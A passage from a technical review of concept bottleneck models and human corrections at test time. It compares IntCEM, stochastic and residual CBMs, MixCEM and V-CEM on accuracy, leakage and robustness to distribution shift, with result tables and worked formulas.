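IntCEM's results could come from asking about more useful concepts or from making better use of the same answers. The results in the paper's appendix are enough to separate these two explanations. The table below gives accuracy after correcting a quarter of the concepts, for three models and three ways of choosing the concepts. One of the models is an IntCEM trained on randomly selected correction sequences instead of sequences chosen by a learned policy.

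| Model | CUB: random | CUB: CooP | CUB: learned policy | CelebA: random | CelebA: CooP | CelebA: learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEM with RandInt | 84.1% | 89.1% | – | 33.3% | 38.8% | – |
| IntCEM, random sequences | 88.5% | – | – | 33.5% | – | – |
| IntCEM | 88.5% | 94.7% | 94.1% | 42.3% | 50.7% | 47.6% |

On CUB, replacing the CEM with an IntCEM adds 4.4 points when both receive random corrections. Replacing random selection with the learned policy adds another 5.6 points to IntCEM, but CooP adds about as much to either model and needs no special training. The learned policy beat CooP on the digit tasks, roughly matched it on CUB and did worse on CelebA, although the paper describes it as equal or better.

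When test-time corrections are random, IntCEMs trained with and without the learned policy perform almost identically on four of the five tasks: CUB, incomplete CUB and both digit tasks. On these tasks, the learned policy therefore helps only by choosing better concepts to correct, not by making the model itself more responsive to corrections.

CelebA is the exception. With random training sequences, IntCEM was no better than the CEM after a quarter of the corrections, and after all of them it reached 53%, compared with 70% for the full version. The imitation loss may do more than train the policy. Skyline's choices depend on the true label, so learning to predict them could lead the network to store more label information in the concept vectors. Consistent with this guess, accuracy before any correction rose from 30.7% to 38.1% as $\lambda_\text{roll}$ increased from 0.1 to 5.

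The version with random sequences also beat RandInt, so it is unclear what improved responsiveness on birds. The growing penalty $\gamma^T$, which the paper uses to avoid penalising early and late errors equally, seems to matter little. The researchers varied $\gamma$ from 0.5 to 2 on CUB, which with $T = 6$ moves the weight on the later prediction from 1.5% to 98.5%, and found only small differences. Even a setting that penalises late errors less than early ones gave nearly the same model.

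IntCEM also differs from RandInt in that it corrects whole groups of concepts, makes more corrections per example, and trains on two label predictions for each photograph. The experiments don't separate the effects of these differences. Allowing only one further correction after the mask made accuracy rise more slowly at test time, which suggests that longer sequences help. But raising the mask probability to 0.75 also slowed this rise, so correcting more concepts in training isn't enough.

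Skyline is an odd policy to imitate because it uses the true label, which a policy in real use would not have. It can correct the digits that support the right answer and leave out those that point away from it. On the incomplete digit task, IntCEM's AUC reached 99.1 after Skyline had corrected half the digits, then fell to 95.0 once every labelled digit was correct. On the complete digit task, after a quarter of the corrections, the learned policy closed only about a sixth of the gap between random selection and Skyline, compared with half on CUB.

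After the IntCEM had finished training, the researchers also trained a separate policy to imitate Skyline. On CUB, this policy was no better than random selection after a quarter of the corrections, but on CelebA it did about as well as the jointly trained policy.

### What the extra training costs

On CUB, an epoch of IntCEM training took 65 seconds, compared with 41 for a CEM, and IntCEM needed 224 epochs on average instead of 174. Multiplying these out gives about four hours instead of two, although the number of epochs varied a lot between runs. The researchers argue that the policy repays this cost because it runs faster than CooP. The saving is around two milliseconds per question on CUB, so it would take millions of questions to break even, and the person answering needs much longer than that anyway. (A loss called $L_\text{mono}$, which the section on partial harm covers, needs no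 policy and costs less to train.)

IntCEM also loses the CEM's tolerance of wrong corrections. A few deliberately wrong concept values reduced its accuracy sharply, and the damage was worse when the learned policy chose which concepts to get wrong. This is to be expected of a model trained only on true corrections, since it has learned to rely on them. The policy also directs a careless user to the most influential concepts, where a mistake does more harm.

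Leakage also rose on four of the five tasks, as measured by an impurity score that estimates how much each concept's representation reveals about other concepts. On CelebA the score was 51% for IntCEM, 41% for the CEM and 24–30% for jointly trained CBMs. The researchers suggest that some of this leakage is healthy, because a CEM can still use it after a correction.

The same losses helped scalar CBMs much less. On incomplete CUB, adding them to a CBM that stores probabilities did not improve it and sometimes made it worse. A CBM that stores logits did improve after many corrections, but its results varied widely between seeds. The researchers partly attributed this to the blocked gradient that also limits RandInt in scalar CBMs.

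### Updating other concepts after a correction

IntCEM's policy chooses the next concept based on earlier answers, but a correction still changes only the concepts the user has answered. In the earlier example of a tern photographed in glare, the birder had to correct three black features one by one. A model that adjusted the crown and breast after the birder corrected the wing might need only one answer.

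Singhi, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Intervention Efficacy via Concept Realignment in Concept Bottleneck Models*, added a small network that takes the list of concepts after a correction, some of them true values and the rest predictions, and returns a new prediction for every concept. The user's corrections then overwrite the network's predictions for those concepts, so the network can't undo them. The label predictor and the rule that picks the next concept to ask about both use the revised list.

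The researchers trained the network on full sequences of corrections simulated on the training set. The loss was the cross-entropy between the revised and true concepts, averaged over the steps. This needs no data beyond the usual concept labels, and the original model can stay frozen. By default, the simulated user corrects the most uncertain concept first.

The revised concepts were much more accurate. On CUB, cutting the concept loss to a tenth of its starting value took 11 corrections with realignment and 23 without. On AwA2, the set of animal photographs, it took about 16 instead of more than 60. The labels improved by less:

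| Target for label accuracy (sequentially trained CBM) | Corrections without realignment | Corrections with realignment |
|---|---|---|
| CUB, 93.9% | about 24 | about 16 |
| AwA2, 98% | 19 | 12 |

On CelebA, where the concepts are few and noisy, the gain was small. Realignment also helped an IntCEM, which needed 11 corrections instead of 20 to cut its concept loss from 0.5 to 0.1, but the gain in label accuracy was again smaller. That makes sense, because many concept errors don't affect the label, and fixing them only makes the explanation more accurate.

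How the label predictor was trained mattered more than realignment did. Singhi and colleagues used the same encoder for their independent and sequential CBMs, so only the label predictors differed. On CUB, realignment raised the sequential model's average accuracy over the intervention curve by roughly two points. The independent model without realignment scored about five points higher than the realigned sequential model, and realigning it added about one more point.

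The network also adapts to the order in which concepts are corrected during training. When concepts were corrected in random order at test time, a network trained with random order clearly outperformed one trained with the most uncertain concepts corrected first. Correcting uncertain concepts first is normally the better rule, so the advantage came from matching the training order to the test order. A model trained for one kind of user may therefore benefit less from the corrections of users who follow a different order.

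### How a correction spreads through a covariance

*Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Vandenhirtz, Laguna et al., 2024) represents the relations between concepts explicitly. Its stochastic CBM (SCBM) predicts a multivariate normal distribution over the concept logits $\eta$, with mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$. The mean indicates how likely each concept is, and the covariance indicates which concepts tend to be wrong together. When a user corrects one concept, the model updates all the others using the standard formula for a conditional normal distribution.

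For two concepts the formula is short. Let concept 1 be "black wing" and concept 2 "black crown", and let $\eta_1'$ be the logit that represents the birder's answer about the wing. The crown's new mean and variance are

$$\bar\mu_2 = \mu_2 + \frac{\Sigma_{12}}{\Sigma_{11}}\,(\eta_1' - \mu_1), \qquad \bar\Sigma_{22} = \Sigma_{22} - \frac{\Sigma_{12}^2}{\Sigma_{11}}.$$

Suppose the encoder gives the wing a mean logit of −2.2 and the crown one of −1.4, which correspond to probabilities of about 0.1 and 0.2. Let both variances be 2 and the covariance 1.5. The birder says that the wing is black, which the model represents as a logit of 1.5. This raises the wing's logit by 3.7, so the crown's mean rises by $(1.5/2) \times 3.7 \approx 2.8$, from −1.4 to about 1.4, and its variance falls from 2 to 0.875. The crown's probability (at the mean logit) rises from 0.2 to 0.8, although the birder corrected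 only the wing.

If each feature counts towards "black tern" with a weight of 2, as in the glare example, the change to the crown adds about 1.2 points to the tern's score, on top of the 1.8 from the wing. With a covariance of zero, only the wing's 1.8 points would have been added. A negative covariance, which one would expect between "black wing" and "grey wing", would lower the prediction for the other concept.

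A wrong answer spreads in the same way. If a birder marks black wings as not black, the formula lowers the crown too.

The choice of logit for an answer given with certainty matters more here than in an ordinary CBM. Suppose the encoder had already given the wing a logit of 2.5 and the birder confirmed the prediction. Koh and colleagues' percentile rule might replace this with 1.5, and the crown's logit would then fall by 0.75 even though the birder agreed with the model. Vandenhirtz and colleagues therefore look for the logits that best fit the user's answers within a 99% confidence region around the prediction, and they allow each logit to move only towards the user's answer.

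For a single concept, this rule gives a shift of about 2.58 standard deviations, which is 3.6 in the wing example, close to the 3.7 above. The shift affects only the other concepts, since the label predictor receives a 1 for the wing. It is the same size whether the birder corrects or confirms the model's prediction, so the rule relies on the encoder to predict small variances when it is confident.

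The researchers trained two versions. One predicts a separate covariance matrix for each photograph, and the other learns a single matrix for the whole dataset, which is easier to inspect. They tested both on synthetic data, CUB and CIFAR-10. For CIFAR-10, they took 143 concepts that the language model GPT-3 had generated and, instead of labelling the images by hand, used CLIP, a model that matches images with text, to decide which concepts each image has.

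Before correction, SCBMs were about as accurate as the other models. When the most uncertain concepts were corrected first, their accuracy rose faster than that of a hard CBM, a CEM or Havasi and colleagues' autoregressive model, especially over the first few corrections. The autoregressive model caught up only when nearly all the concepts had been corrected, and it took about 15 times as long to make predictions on CUB. Part of the SCBM's gain may come from a better choice of concepts to correct, because its uncertainty estimates were more accurate on both image datasets. The SCBM also did well when the concepts to correct were chosen at random.

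The comparison with the CEM does not test RandInt, however, because Vandenhirtz and colleagues left it out so that none of the models would be trained for corrections. CUB also suits the method unusually well, because majority voting gives each species a single concept profile. A covariance matrix can learn these profiles and use a few answers to fill in the rest of a profile.

### Adding a covariance to a trained model

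Hoffmann and colleagues asked whether a developer could get these benefits without training a new model. To build their post-hoc SCBM, they freeze an existing CBM and train only a small module that predicts the covariance. Switching the module off restores the original predictions exactly, which could matter if a regulator has already approved the CBM.

They also trained a second version of the module with their fixed-number variant of RandInt. In each epoch, the program corrects a random 20% of the concepts 20 times per photograph, each time spreading the corrections through the covariance before computing the loss. The CBM stays frozen, so the corrections train only the covariance. The experiment therefore directly tests whether random corrections add anything to covariance alone.

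The results are for CUB, with one covariance matrix for the whole dataset. The two middle columns average accuracy over the whole intervention curve.

| Model | Accuracy, no corrections | Average, most uncertain first | Average, random order | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBM | 67.4% | 95.5% | 89.3% | 2 hours |
| SCBM trained from scratch | 65.5% | 96.7% | 90.9% | 2.3 hours |
| CBM plus covariance | 68.4% | 96.8% | 90.8% | 12 minutes extra |
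| CBM plus covariance trained with corrections | 68.2% | 97.0% | 88.5% | 3.9 hours extra |

When test-time corrections started with the most uncertain concepts, the covariance added 1.3 points to the average, and training with random corrections added another 0.2 but took 19 times as long. When the test-time corrections came in random order, training with random corrections lowered the model's performance below even that of the original CBM. The paper's discussion of random order says the post-hoc models beat the CBM, but this is true only of the version trained without corrections.

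This result is odd because the module was trained on exactly this kind of random correction, and the paper does not explain it. The module had certainly adapted to other details of its training, in which the program set corrected concepts to values very close to 0 or 1. When the test used Koh and colleagues' percentiles instead, the average fell from 97.1% to 90.4% when the most uncertain concepts were corrected first, and from 88.5% to 78.0% when the order was random. The version without correction training lost much less.

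An SCBM trained from scratch also did better than either post-hoc model over the first few corrections, which are the ones a real user is most likely to make. The post-hoc model trained with corrections overtook it only after about 20. Hoffmann and colleagues trained with only one fixed number of corrections, selected at random, and they suggest varying both the number and the selection method. They tested only on CUB, an image dataset. The experiments on IntCEM and realignment also used only images, so none of these experiments show how training with corrections would work in a language model.

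### Spreading a correction into a side channel

When the concept set is incomplete, updating the labelled concepts may not be enough, because a side channel can keep its old value. In the earlier tern model, with the logit $c + 4z - 2.5$, correcting the wing colour $c$ raised the tern's probability only to 0.18 because $z$, the unlabelled copy of the wing colour, stayed at 0. If the correction also moved $z$ to 0.8, the logit would be 1.7 and the probability 0.85.

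In *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) built a model that predicts one normal distribution over the concept logits and unlabelled residual logits. Correcting a concept can therefore update the residuals through their shared covariance. They also added the loss $L_\text{int}$, the task loss after correcting every concept, which Espinosa Zarlenga had used on a model with 500 unlabelled units. In the new model, the residuals adjust to the true concepts before the label predictor uses both.

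The residuals restored much of the accuracy that an ordinary SCBM loses when concepts are missing. With 22 of the 112 bird concepts, accuracy before correction was 49% for an SCBM, 65% for a CEM trained with RandInt and 68% for the new model. With 9 of the 85 animal concepts in AwA2, the SCBM reached 68% and the other two about 92%.

On the incomplete bird task, the new model passed 90% accuracy once all 22 concepts were correct. It beat the CEM after a few corrections and nearly matched it after all of them. A linear classifier given only the true values of those concepts reached 85%, so the model must have combined the corrected concepts with other information from the photograph.

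Marcou and colleagues then raised the number of residuals from 20 to 500. Without $L_\text{int}$, the larger model's accuracy stayed almost flat as they corrected more concepts. With $L_\text{int}$, it responded to corrections about as well as the small model. Both versions of the larger model had the covariance between concepts and residuals, and their concept predictions improved similarly, so such a covariance does not by itself make the label predictor use a correction.

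It is less clear how much the covariance contributes once $L_\text{int}$ is included. Espinosa Zarlenga's model had no such covariance and also responded well to corrections, and the new experiments vary the loss and the number of residuals but never remove the covariance. Marcou and colleagues point out that the covariance may be small even when a residual tracks a concept closely. If $z$ is high on every photograph with black wings, the model can store that relation in the means of $z$ and the wing concept, which both depend on the photograph. The covariance describes only how the two vary together around those means for a single photograph, and if it is close to zero, correcting the wing concept barely changes $z$.

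Spreading a correction can also make the other concepts less accurate. On both versions of the animal data, the new model's concept predictions got slightly worse after the first corrections before recovering. An ordinary SCBM showed a similar dip on the complete version.

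## Corrections on inputs unlike the training data

Most of the experiments so far tested corrections on inputs that resembled the training data. In practice, inputs may differ from that data, which researchers call a distribution shift. For example, a photograph may be blurred or noisy, or a familiar bird may appear against an unfamiliar background. A person's corrections should help most in these cases, because the encoder makes more mistakes.

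*Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* shows that a model that responds well to corrections on familiar inputs can respond poorly on shifted ones. On the AwA2 animal photographs, correcting all 85 concepts raised the accuracy of a CEM trained with RandInt from 91% to 99%. On the same photographs with added noise, correcting all 85 concepts raised its accuracy from 20% to only 45%.

### Leakage poisoning

The paper traces the failure to the extra information that a CEM's vectors carry about the photograph. When the input differs from the training data, this information can become misleading, and it stays in the model after a correction. The researchers call this problem leakage poisoning.

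Suppose camera noise lowers the tern's "black wing" probability to 0.4. The birder corrects it to 1, and the mixture becomes $\hat{c}^+$ alone, which is the right vector to select. But the network computed $\hat{c}^+$ from the noisy photograph, and the correction doesn't change the vector itself. The label predictor was trained on "present" vectors computed from clear photographs, so it may predict the wrong label from this one.

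With a linear label predictor, the remaining error is easy to write down. Let $v_i(x)$ be the vector for concept $i$'s true state in a clear photograph $x$, and let $\tilde{x}$ be the noisy version. Once the user has corrected every concept, a species with weights $w_i$ gets the score

$$s(\tilde{x}) = s(x) + \sum_i w_i \cdot \big(v_i(\tilde{x}) - v_i(x)\big).$$

The user has nothing left to correct, so the sum on the right remains. Its errors might cancel out, but they could also point in the same direction, because the network computes all the vectors from one hidden vector.

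A scalar CBM that stores probabilities doesn't have this problem, because a correction replaces the probability with 0 or 1 whatever the photograph looks like. Once every concept has its correct value, the label predictor receives the same input for the clear and noisy versions of a photograph, so its accuracy must be the same on both. In a CEM, the vectors for clear and noisy bird photographs formed separate clusters on a two-dimensional map, even after the researchers had corrected every concept.

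An experiment by Skirzyński and colleagues suggests that a CEM's vectors can still contain useful information about unfamiliar inputs, but in a form the label predictor can't use. They tested a CEM on pictures of robots with foot types absent from its training data, and foot shape was not a labelled concept. A classifier trained on the CEM's vectors for these new robots identified the foot shape with 99% accuracy. Classifiers trained on the vectors for familiar robots were only 30% to 90% accurate on the new ones. The CEM's label predictor had also been trained only on familiar robots, and it made little use of the information.

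### Which models recovered on noisy images

The main tests in *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* used six image tasks: CUB and AwA2, each with complete and incomplete concept sets, plus CIFAR-10 and CelebA. The researchers corrupted at most 10% of the colour values in each test image, setting half of these to the maximum and half to zero. They then corrected randomly chosen concepts, or whole groups of concepts where the dataset had them.

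The baselines included ProbCBM, a probabilistic model that also represents concepts as vectors. When a user corrects a concept, ProbCBM replaces its vector with a learned one that is the same for every input. The table gives accuracy after correction of every concept, first on clean images and then on noisy ones. (MixCEM is the paper's own model.)

| Model | Corrections in training | CUB, incomplete | AwA2 | AwA2, incomplete | CelebA |
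|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar CBM | none listed | 79.6 / 79.6 | 99.5 / 99.5 | 69.6 / 69.6 | 40.2 / 40.2 |
| ProbCBM | random, 0.5 | 87.8 / 87.8 | 100 / 100 | 75.6 / 75.6 | 63.0 / 63.0 |
| Hybrid CBM | none listed | 87.5 / 24.3 | 99.5 / 99.3 | 92.4 / 28.6 | 36.4 / 10.9 |
| CEM | RandInt, 0.25 | 92.1 / 44.6 | 98.9 / 44.8 | 96.7 / 35.5 | 54.8 / 11.8 |
| IntCEM | learned sequences | 96.1 / 78.0 | 99.6 / 64.7 | 96.8 / 42.1 | 68.8 / 33.2 |
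| MixCEM | RandInt, 0.25 | 96.6 / 90.4 | 100 / 100 | 98.5 / 83.7 | 69.2 / 62.5 |

Training on corrections doesn't by itself protect a model against distribution shift. The CEM was trained with RandInt and still failed on noisy images, while noise did not reduce the accuracy of the scalar CBM, which was trained without corrections, once every concept was set to its correct value. RandInt corrects concepts on training photographs, so the label predictor learns only from vectors computed from those photographs.

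More training on corrections may still help. IntCEM ended with higher accuracy than the CEM on noisy images in all six tasks, and the researchers suggest this is because its vectors stay closer to their usual range after correction. But on the animal tasks and CelebA, its accuracy remained far below what it reached on clean images. The comparison also lacks a CEM trained without RandInt, so it can't show whether RandInt gave some smaller benefit.

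CEMs don't always fail either. On CUB with all 112 concepts, the CEM reached 96.1% on noisy photographs and IntCEM 99.7%. It is unclear why the CEM recovers on birds but not on animals, since both concept sets are complete. The hybrid's results are easier to explain. It recovered on both complete tasks but not on the incomplete ones, where its label predictor has to rely on the side channel for whatever the concepts leave out.

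Final accuracy is a better measure of whether a model has recovered than the gain from correction, because noise lowers the starting accuracy. On the incomplete animal task, corrections raised the scalar CBM's accuracy on noisy images from 15% to 70%, but reduced its accuracy on clean images from 76% to the same 70%.

### A floor for accuracy after correction

The researchers argue that a model should meet a minimum standard, which they call bounded intervenability, on any input distribution. After a user corrects some set of concepts, the model should be at least as accurate as the best classifier that receives only those true values. If the photograph has become useless, the model should do no worse than if it ignored the photograph. This standard differs from Verghese and colleagues' definition of harm, which compares the model with its own uncorrected predictions. Correcting all the concepts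 raised the CEM's accuracy on noisy animal images from 20% to 45%, so it did no harm on average by that definition, but a classifier using the concepts alone would have reached 100%.

The standard also assumes that the relation between concepts and labels stays the same. If a hospital changed its grading rules, any of these models could assign the wrong grade even when given the correct clinical signs.

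Training the best classifier for every possible set of concepts would be impractical, so the researchers estimated how well such classifiers would perform by training one small network on true concept values, with a quarter of them hidden at random. MixCEM's curves usually stayed near or above this estimate, with exceptions on CIFAR-10 and briefly on CelebA.

The estimate is too low on CelebA, however. It is 54.8% with all six concepts known, but ProbCBM reached 63.0% using only those six values. The researchers take MixCEM's 62.5% on noisy faces, which is above the estimated floor, as a sign that it still extracts useful extra information from shifted inputs, but ProbCBM did slightly better without such information. The evidence from the incomplete animal task is stronger, since MixCEM reached 83.7% there and the models restricted to concept values reached at most about 76%.

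### How MixCEM limits the residual

MixCEM splits each of a CEM's vectors into a part that never changes and a part that depends on the photograph. For each concept it works as follows:

1. Training learns two fixed vectors, $\bar{c}^+$ for "present" and $\bar{c}^-$ for "absent". Every photograph shares them.
2. Two linear layers compute residuals, $r^+(x)$ and $r^-(x)$, from the photograph.
3. A scoring function reads the fixed vectors with their residuals added and predicts the concept's probability $\hat{p}$.
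4. The model shrinks the residuals according to its uncertainty about the concept:

$$c^{\pm} = \bar{c}^{\pm} + \big(1 - H(\hat{p})\big)\, r^{\pm}(x).$$

5. It mixes $c^+$ and $c^-$ in proportion to $\hat{p}$, as a CEM does, and passes the result to a linear label predictor.

Here $H$ is the binary entropy, $-\hat{p}\log_2\hat{p} - (1-\hat{p})\log_2(1-\hat{p})$, which is 1 at a probability of 0.5 and 0 at certainty. If the model gives "black wing" a probability of 0.99 on a clear photograph, it keeps 92% of the residual. If it gives a probability of 0.4 on the noisy photograph, it keeps 3%. Correcting the concept changes only the mixing in step 5, so the size of the residual still depends on the model's original prediction. When the birder corrects the wing on the noisy photograph, the label predictor therefore receives almost exactly the fixed vector $\bar{c}^+$.

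This works because shifted inputs tend to make concept predictions less certain, as the researchers found on noisy bird photographs. It works less well when the model is confidently wrong. If MixCEM gives a probability of 0.1 that a black wing is black, it keeps 53% of the residual, and the birder's correction doesn't remove it.

To make the fixed vectors useful on their own, training minimises

$$L_Y\big(y, f(\hat{c})\big) + \lambda_c L_C + \lambda_p L_Y\big(y, f(\bar{c})\big).$$

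The last term is the task loss when the label predictor receives only the fixed vectors selected by the true concepts. It closely resembles $L_\text{int}$, the loss after correcting every concept, but is computed without the residuals. This trains the label predictor for the case where a user corrects every concept on a badly shifted input.

Training also applies RandInt with probability 0.25 and drops residuals with probability 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9, depending on the dataset. At test time, the model makes 50 predictions, each with different residuals dropped, and averages them. On most datasets, the researchers also used Platt scaling on validation data after training to make the concept probabilities better reflect how often the model was right.

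Reducing $\lambda_p$ made the model respond less well to corrections on both clean and noisy bird images. Platt scaling helped on noisy images, particularly in the incomplete bird and animal tasks, as one would expect if the entropy rule helps. But no ablation removes only that rule, so its own contribution remains uncertain. The paper does not claim that RandInt helps on shifted inputs.

### MixCEM's results and costs

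On clean data, MixCEM's uncorrected accuracy stayed within about two points of the CEM's on every task, and MixCEM responded to corrections about as well as IntCEM. The paper states that MixCEM has the largest area under the correction curve on all six tasks, clean and noisy, but its tabulated results contradict this. IntCEM's average was slightly higher on clean CUB, CIFAR-10 and CelebA. On noisy CIFAR-10, the scalar CBM scored 71.3 against MixCEM's 68.5, and on noisy CelebA, ProbCBM was slightly ahead.

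Recovery also takes a lot of corrections. On noisy CUB photographs with a complete concept set, MixCEM started at 17% accuracy. Correcting five or six concept groups, a fifth of the total, raised this to 62%. That is almost twice the CEM's 33%, but well below the 77% MixCEM achieves on clean photographs without any corrections.

The researchers tried several other shifts:

- **Blur, low resolution, and rotation or rescaling**, on incomplete CUB and both animal tasks. With images reduced to a quarter of their size and every concept corrected, MixCEM was up to about 20 points more accurate than the CEM and IntCEM.
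- **A new source of digits.** The models learned to judge the sum of eleven handwritten digits, with labels for only five of them, and then received photographs of house numbers. With all five corrected, MixCEM's AUC was about 31 points above the CEM's, 7 above IntCEM's and 3 above ProbCBM's. The first gap exaggerates the effect of the shift, because the CEM was hard to train on this task at all.
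- **Misleading backgrounds.** In TravelingBirds, a version of CUB, each species appears against one kind of background in training and another in testing. With incomplete concepts, MixCEM beat IntCEM by more than 10 points after full correction. With complete concepts and no corrections, ProbCBM, the scalar CBM and the hybrid all did better than MixCEM.

MixCEM has more parameters than a CEM and more settings to tune. A training epoch on CUB took 50 seconds, compared with 30 for the CEM and 54 for IntCEM. MixCEM's predictions took about 4% longer than the CEM's. A developer can also train MixCEM on IntCEM's learned correction sequences. On bird images that differed from the training data, this combination, using its learned policy, gave better correction curves than any of the other models.

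### V-CEM replaces the whole vector

De Santis, Ciravegna and colleagues (2025) proposed a simpler remedy in *V-CEM*. Their variational concept embedding model also learns two fixed vectors per concept, $\mu^+$ and $\mu^-$. Without corrections, it computes a concept's vector from the photograph and the predicted concept. When a user corrects the concept, the model replaces that vector with $\mu^+$ or $\mu^-$, so the concept's new vector contains no information from the shifted input.

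This substitution would confuse the label predictor if the fixed vectors looked nothing like the computed ones. The encoder therefore predicts a normal distribution for each vector, with mean $\hat{\mu}_j$ and variances $\sigma_{jz}^2$ over its $m$ dimensions, and training penalises its distance from the matching fixed vector:

$$L_p = \frac{1}{2}\sum_j\Big(\lVert\hat{\mu}_j - \mu_j\rVert^2 + \sum_{z=1}^{m}\big(\sigma_{jz}^2 - 1 - \log\sigma_{jz}^2\big)\Big).$$

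The squared distance resembles the minimal CBM's penalty, which pulls each stored number towards 3 or −3, except that V-CEM learns its targets. The model behaves like a CEM when $L_p$ has no weight. A large weight makes it behave more like a scalar CBM, so it responds more to corrections on shifted inputs but is less accurate on inputs like the training data.

De Santis and colleagues tested V-CEM on two digit tasks, CelebA, restaurant reviews and film reviews. They shifted the inputs by blending in Gaussian noise, $\tilde{x} = (1-\theta)x + \theta\epsilon$, where $\theta$ sets the amount of noise. They trained every concept-based model with random corrections, with probability 0.5 for ProbCBM and 0.25 for the rest. The CEM still barely responded to corrections on noisy inputs, which is further evidence that RandInt doesn't prevent this failure.

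V-CEM responded to corrections about as well as scalar CBMs, and better than ProbCBM except on film reviews. The paper gives these results only as curves. On clean inputs, V-CEM's accuracy was close to or above the CEM's on all five datasets. On CelebA, both reached 64.5%, while the better of two scalar CBMs reached 51.0%.

Neither paper tests the other's model, so a comparison has to rely on how the two work.

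| | MixCEM | V-CEM |
|---|---|---|
| Vector after a correction | fixed vector plus a scaled residual | fixed vector only |
| Confident mistake on a shifted input | much of the residual remains after correction | the correction removes it |
| Uncorrected concept on a shifted input | residual shrinks if the model is uncertain | vector still depends on the input |
| Incomplete concepts on a familiar input | keeps most of the extra information after correction | loses it for each corrected concept |

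V-CEM should therefore be safer when a user corrects every concept and the concepts determine the label. If the concept set is incomplete, full correction leaves V-CEM only the concept values to predict from. ProbCBM, which makes the same kind of replacement, ended at 75.6% on the incomplete animal task for both clean and noisy images, while MixCEM ended at 98.5% on clean images and 83.7% on noisy ones.

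A fixed vector also helps only if it has been trained well. Skirzyński and colleagues found that when ProbCBM's detector can't recognise a concept, the concept's "present" and "absent" vectors are almost identical. Correcting that concept then achieves nothing. V-CEM may be less prone to this, since RandInt passes its fixed vectors to the label predictor during training, which lets the task loss improve them.

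The covariance in Marcou and colleagues' model might look like another remedy, because it updates the side channel after a correction. But with every concept corrected, the residuals' new mean is

$$\mu_r(x) + \Sigma_{rc}\Sigma_{cc}^{-1}\big(z_c^\text{int} - \mu_c(x)\big),$$

where $z_c^\text{int}$ holds the corrected logits. The correction adjusts the old mean $\mu_r(x)$ without replacing it, so errors from a shifted photograph can persist. The label predictor receives each residual as a 0 or 1, which keeps individual values in their usual range but doesn't rule out unfamiliar combinations. The experimental setup includes no shifted inputs, so this is still untested.

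### Realistic shifts and warning signs

Most of the shifts in these experiments are artificial changes to existing test sets, although noise, blur and low resolution also occur in practice, and the background and house-number tests are closer to a real change of setting. *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* motivates the problem with a noisy X-ray that an expert can still read, but none of its datasets are medical. Neither it nor the V-CEM paper tests models on data from a new hospital, scanner or patient population.

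Tests could also cover more types of image corruption. *Hyperbolic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses a standard set of 15, including weather effects, to measure how stable a model's concepts are. On noisy images, the overlap between the concepts a baseline CBM found before and after corruption fell as low as 0.3, where 1 would mean no change. With that little overlap, a user would have many concepts to correct.

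The simulated expert can also answer correctly no matter how degraded the image is, but a birder might not be able to make out the bill shape in a photograph reduced to a quarter of its size. The MixCEM researchers acknowledge that their model may fail when a shift makes a concept unreadable, because nobody can then correct that concept.

Users would also need to know when to intervene. MixCEM reduces its residuals automatically, but at 17% accuracy on noisy bird images it is close to useless until someone corrects it. Its concept uncertainty could serve as a warning, but the paper doesn't test this, so there is no estimate of how many shifted inputs it would catch or how many false alarms it would raise. A clear photograph of an ambiguous feature can also produce high uncertainty. De Santis and colleagues say that V-CEM cannot detect shifted inputs.

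The concept list may not reveal the problem either. After full correction, a CEM shows the same list for a clean photograph and a noisy one, even if it labels only the clean one correctly. People can often see noise or blur, but in TravelingBirds the photograph may be clear. The yellow-headed blackbird appears on aircraft carriers in the training set and in saunas in the test set. A birder can see the sauna but has no way of knowing that the model learned to associate the species with aircraft carriers.

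## When correcting only some concepts makes predictions worse

Corrections can also make predictions worse on familiar inputs. Verghese and colleagues trained bird models with a loss designed to make corrections work. Correcting all 50 concepts made these models slightly better on average, but in 91% of the random correction orders, the model was worse at some point along the way than with no corrections.

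The paper appeared in October 2026, late in a dispute about leakage, the extra information that concept representations carry. Some researchers want to remove this information. In a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML earlier that year, Espinosa Zarlenga argued that models with incomplete concept sets often need it, and that a suitable training loss can make it harmless. The October paper, which he co-authored, keeps the first claim and revises the second.

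### The case for removing leakage

*Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* adds a penalty on the information that the stored concepts $\hat{C}$ carry about the photograph $X$. If $A$ is the hidden layer from which the model predicts its concepts, training tries to maximise

$$I(A;\hat{C}) + I(\hat{C};Y) - \beta\, I(X;\hat{C}).$$

The middle term rewards information about the label, and the last one penalizes all information taken from the photograph. The researchers built one version that replaces these terms with cross-entropies and another that estimates $I(X;\hat{C})$ directly from random batches of training images. They set $\beta$ to 0.5 after trying several values and finding none clearly best.

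They then added the penalty to a range of existing CBMs. The table gives results on birds for the version that estimates the information directly. A lower impurity score means less leakage between concepts. Each cell gives the value without the penalty, then with it.

| Model | Species accuracy | Impurity, all concepts | Impurity, most predictive half removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft, joint | 70.8% / 72.6% | 4.7 / 2.0 | 16.3 / 13.2 |
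| Hard, independent | 64.4% / 69.1% | 3.8 / 3.7 | 14.3 / 14.0 |
| IntCEM | 75.9% / 77.3% | 8.7 / 6.1 | 20.9 / 18.0 |
| Autoregressive | 76.1% / 77.4% | 3.9 / 2.7 | 14.2 / 11.1 |

Accuracy rose for every bird model. On the AwA2 animals the changes were small, some up and some down, but on aPY, a set of everyday objects, the soft joint model improved from 79.7% to 86.0%, almost matching a network with no concepts. The penalised models also gained accuracy with each further group of corrected concepts, while the ordinary soft joint model lost some accuracy partway through. These curves average over random choices of groups, so a steady rise doesn't rule out that correcting particular groups makes predictions worse.

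It's less clear that removing leakage caused the improvement. The hard independent model gained the most accuracy in the table, yet its impurity barely changed. The researchers found that ordinary CBMs sometimes carried less information about the photograph than the penalised ones, although the penalty is supposed to reduce that information. They suggest that ordinary CBMs compress so much that they lose useful features. If so, the penalty helps in some way other than the one its formula suggests.

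Missing concepts are a bigger obstacle to eliminating leakage, as the last column shows. Removing half the concepts raised the penalised soft joint model's impurity from 2.0 to 13.2, nearly three times the score of the unpenalised model with its full set, so the incomplete set created far more leakage than the penalty removed. The objective even encourages some of this leakage, because $I(\hat{C};Y)$ rewards a model for storing the information about the label that the missing concepts would have provided.

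### Sufficiency and localisation

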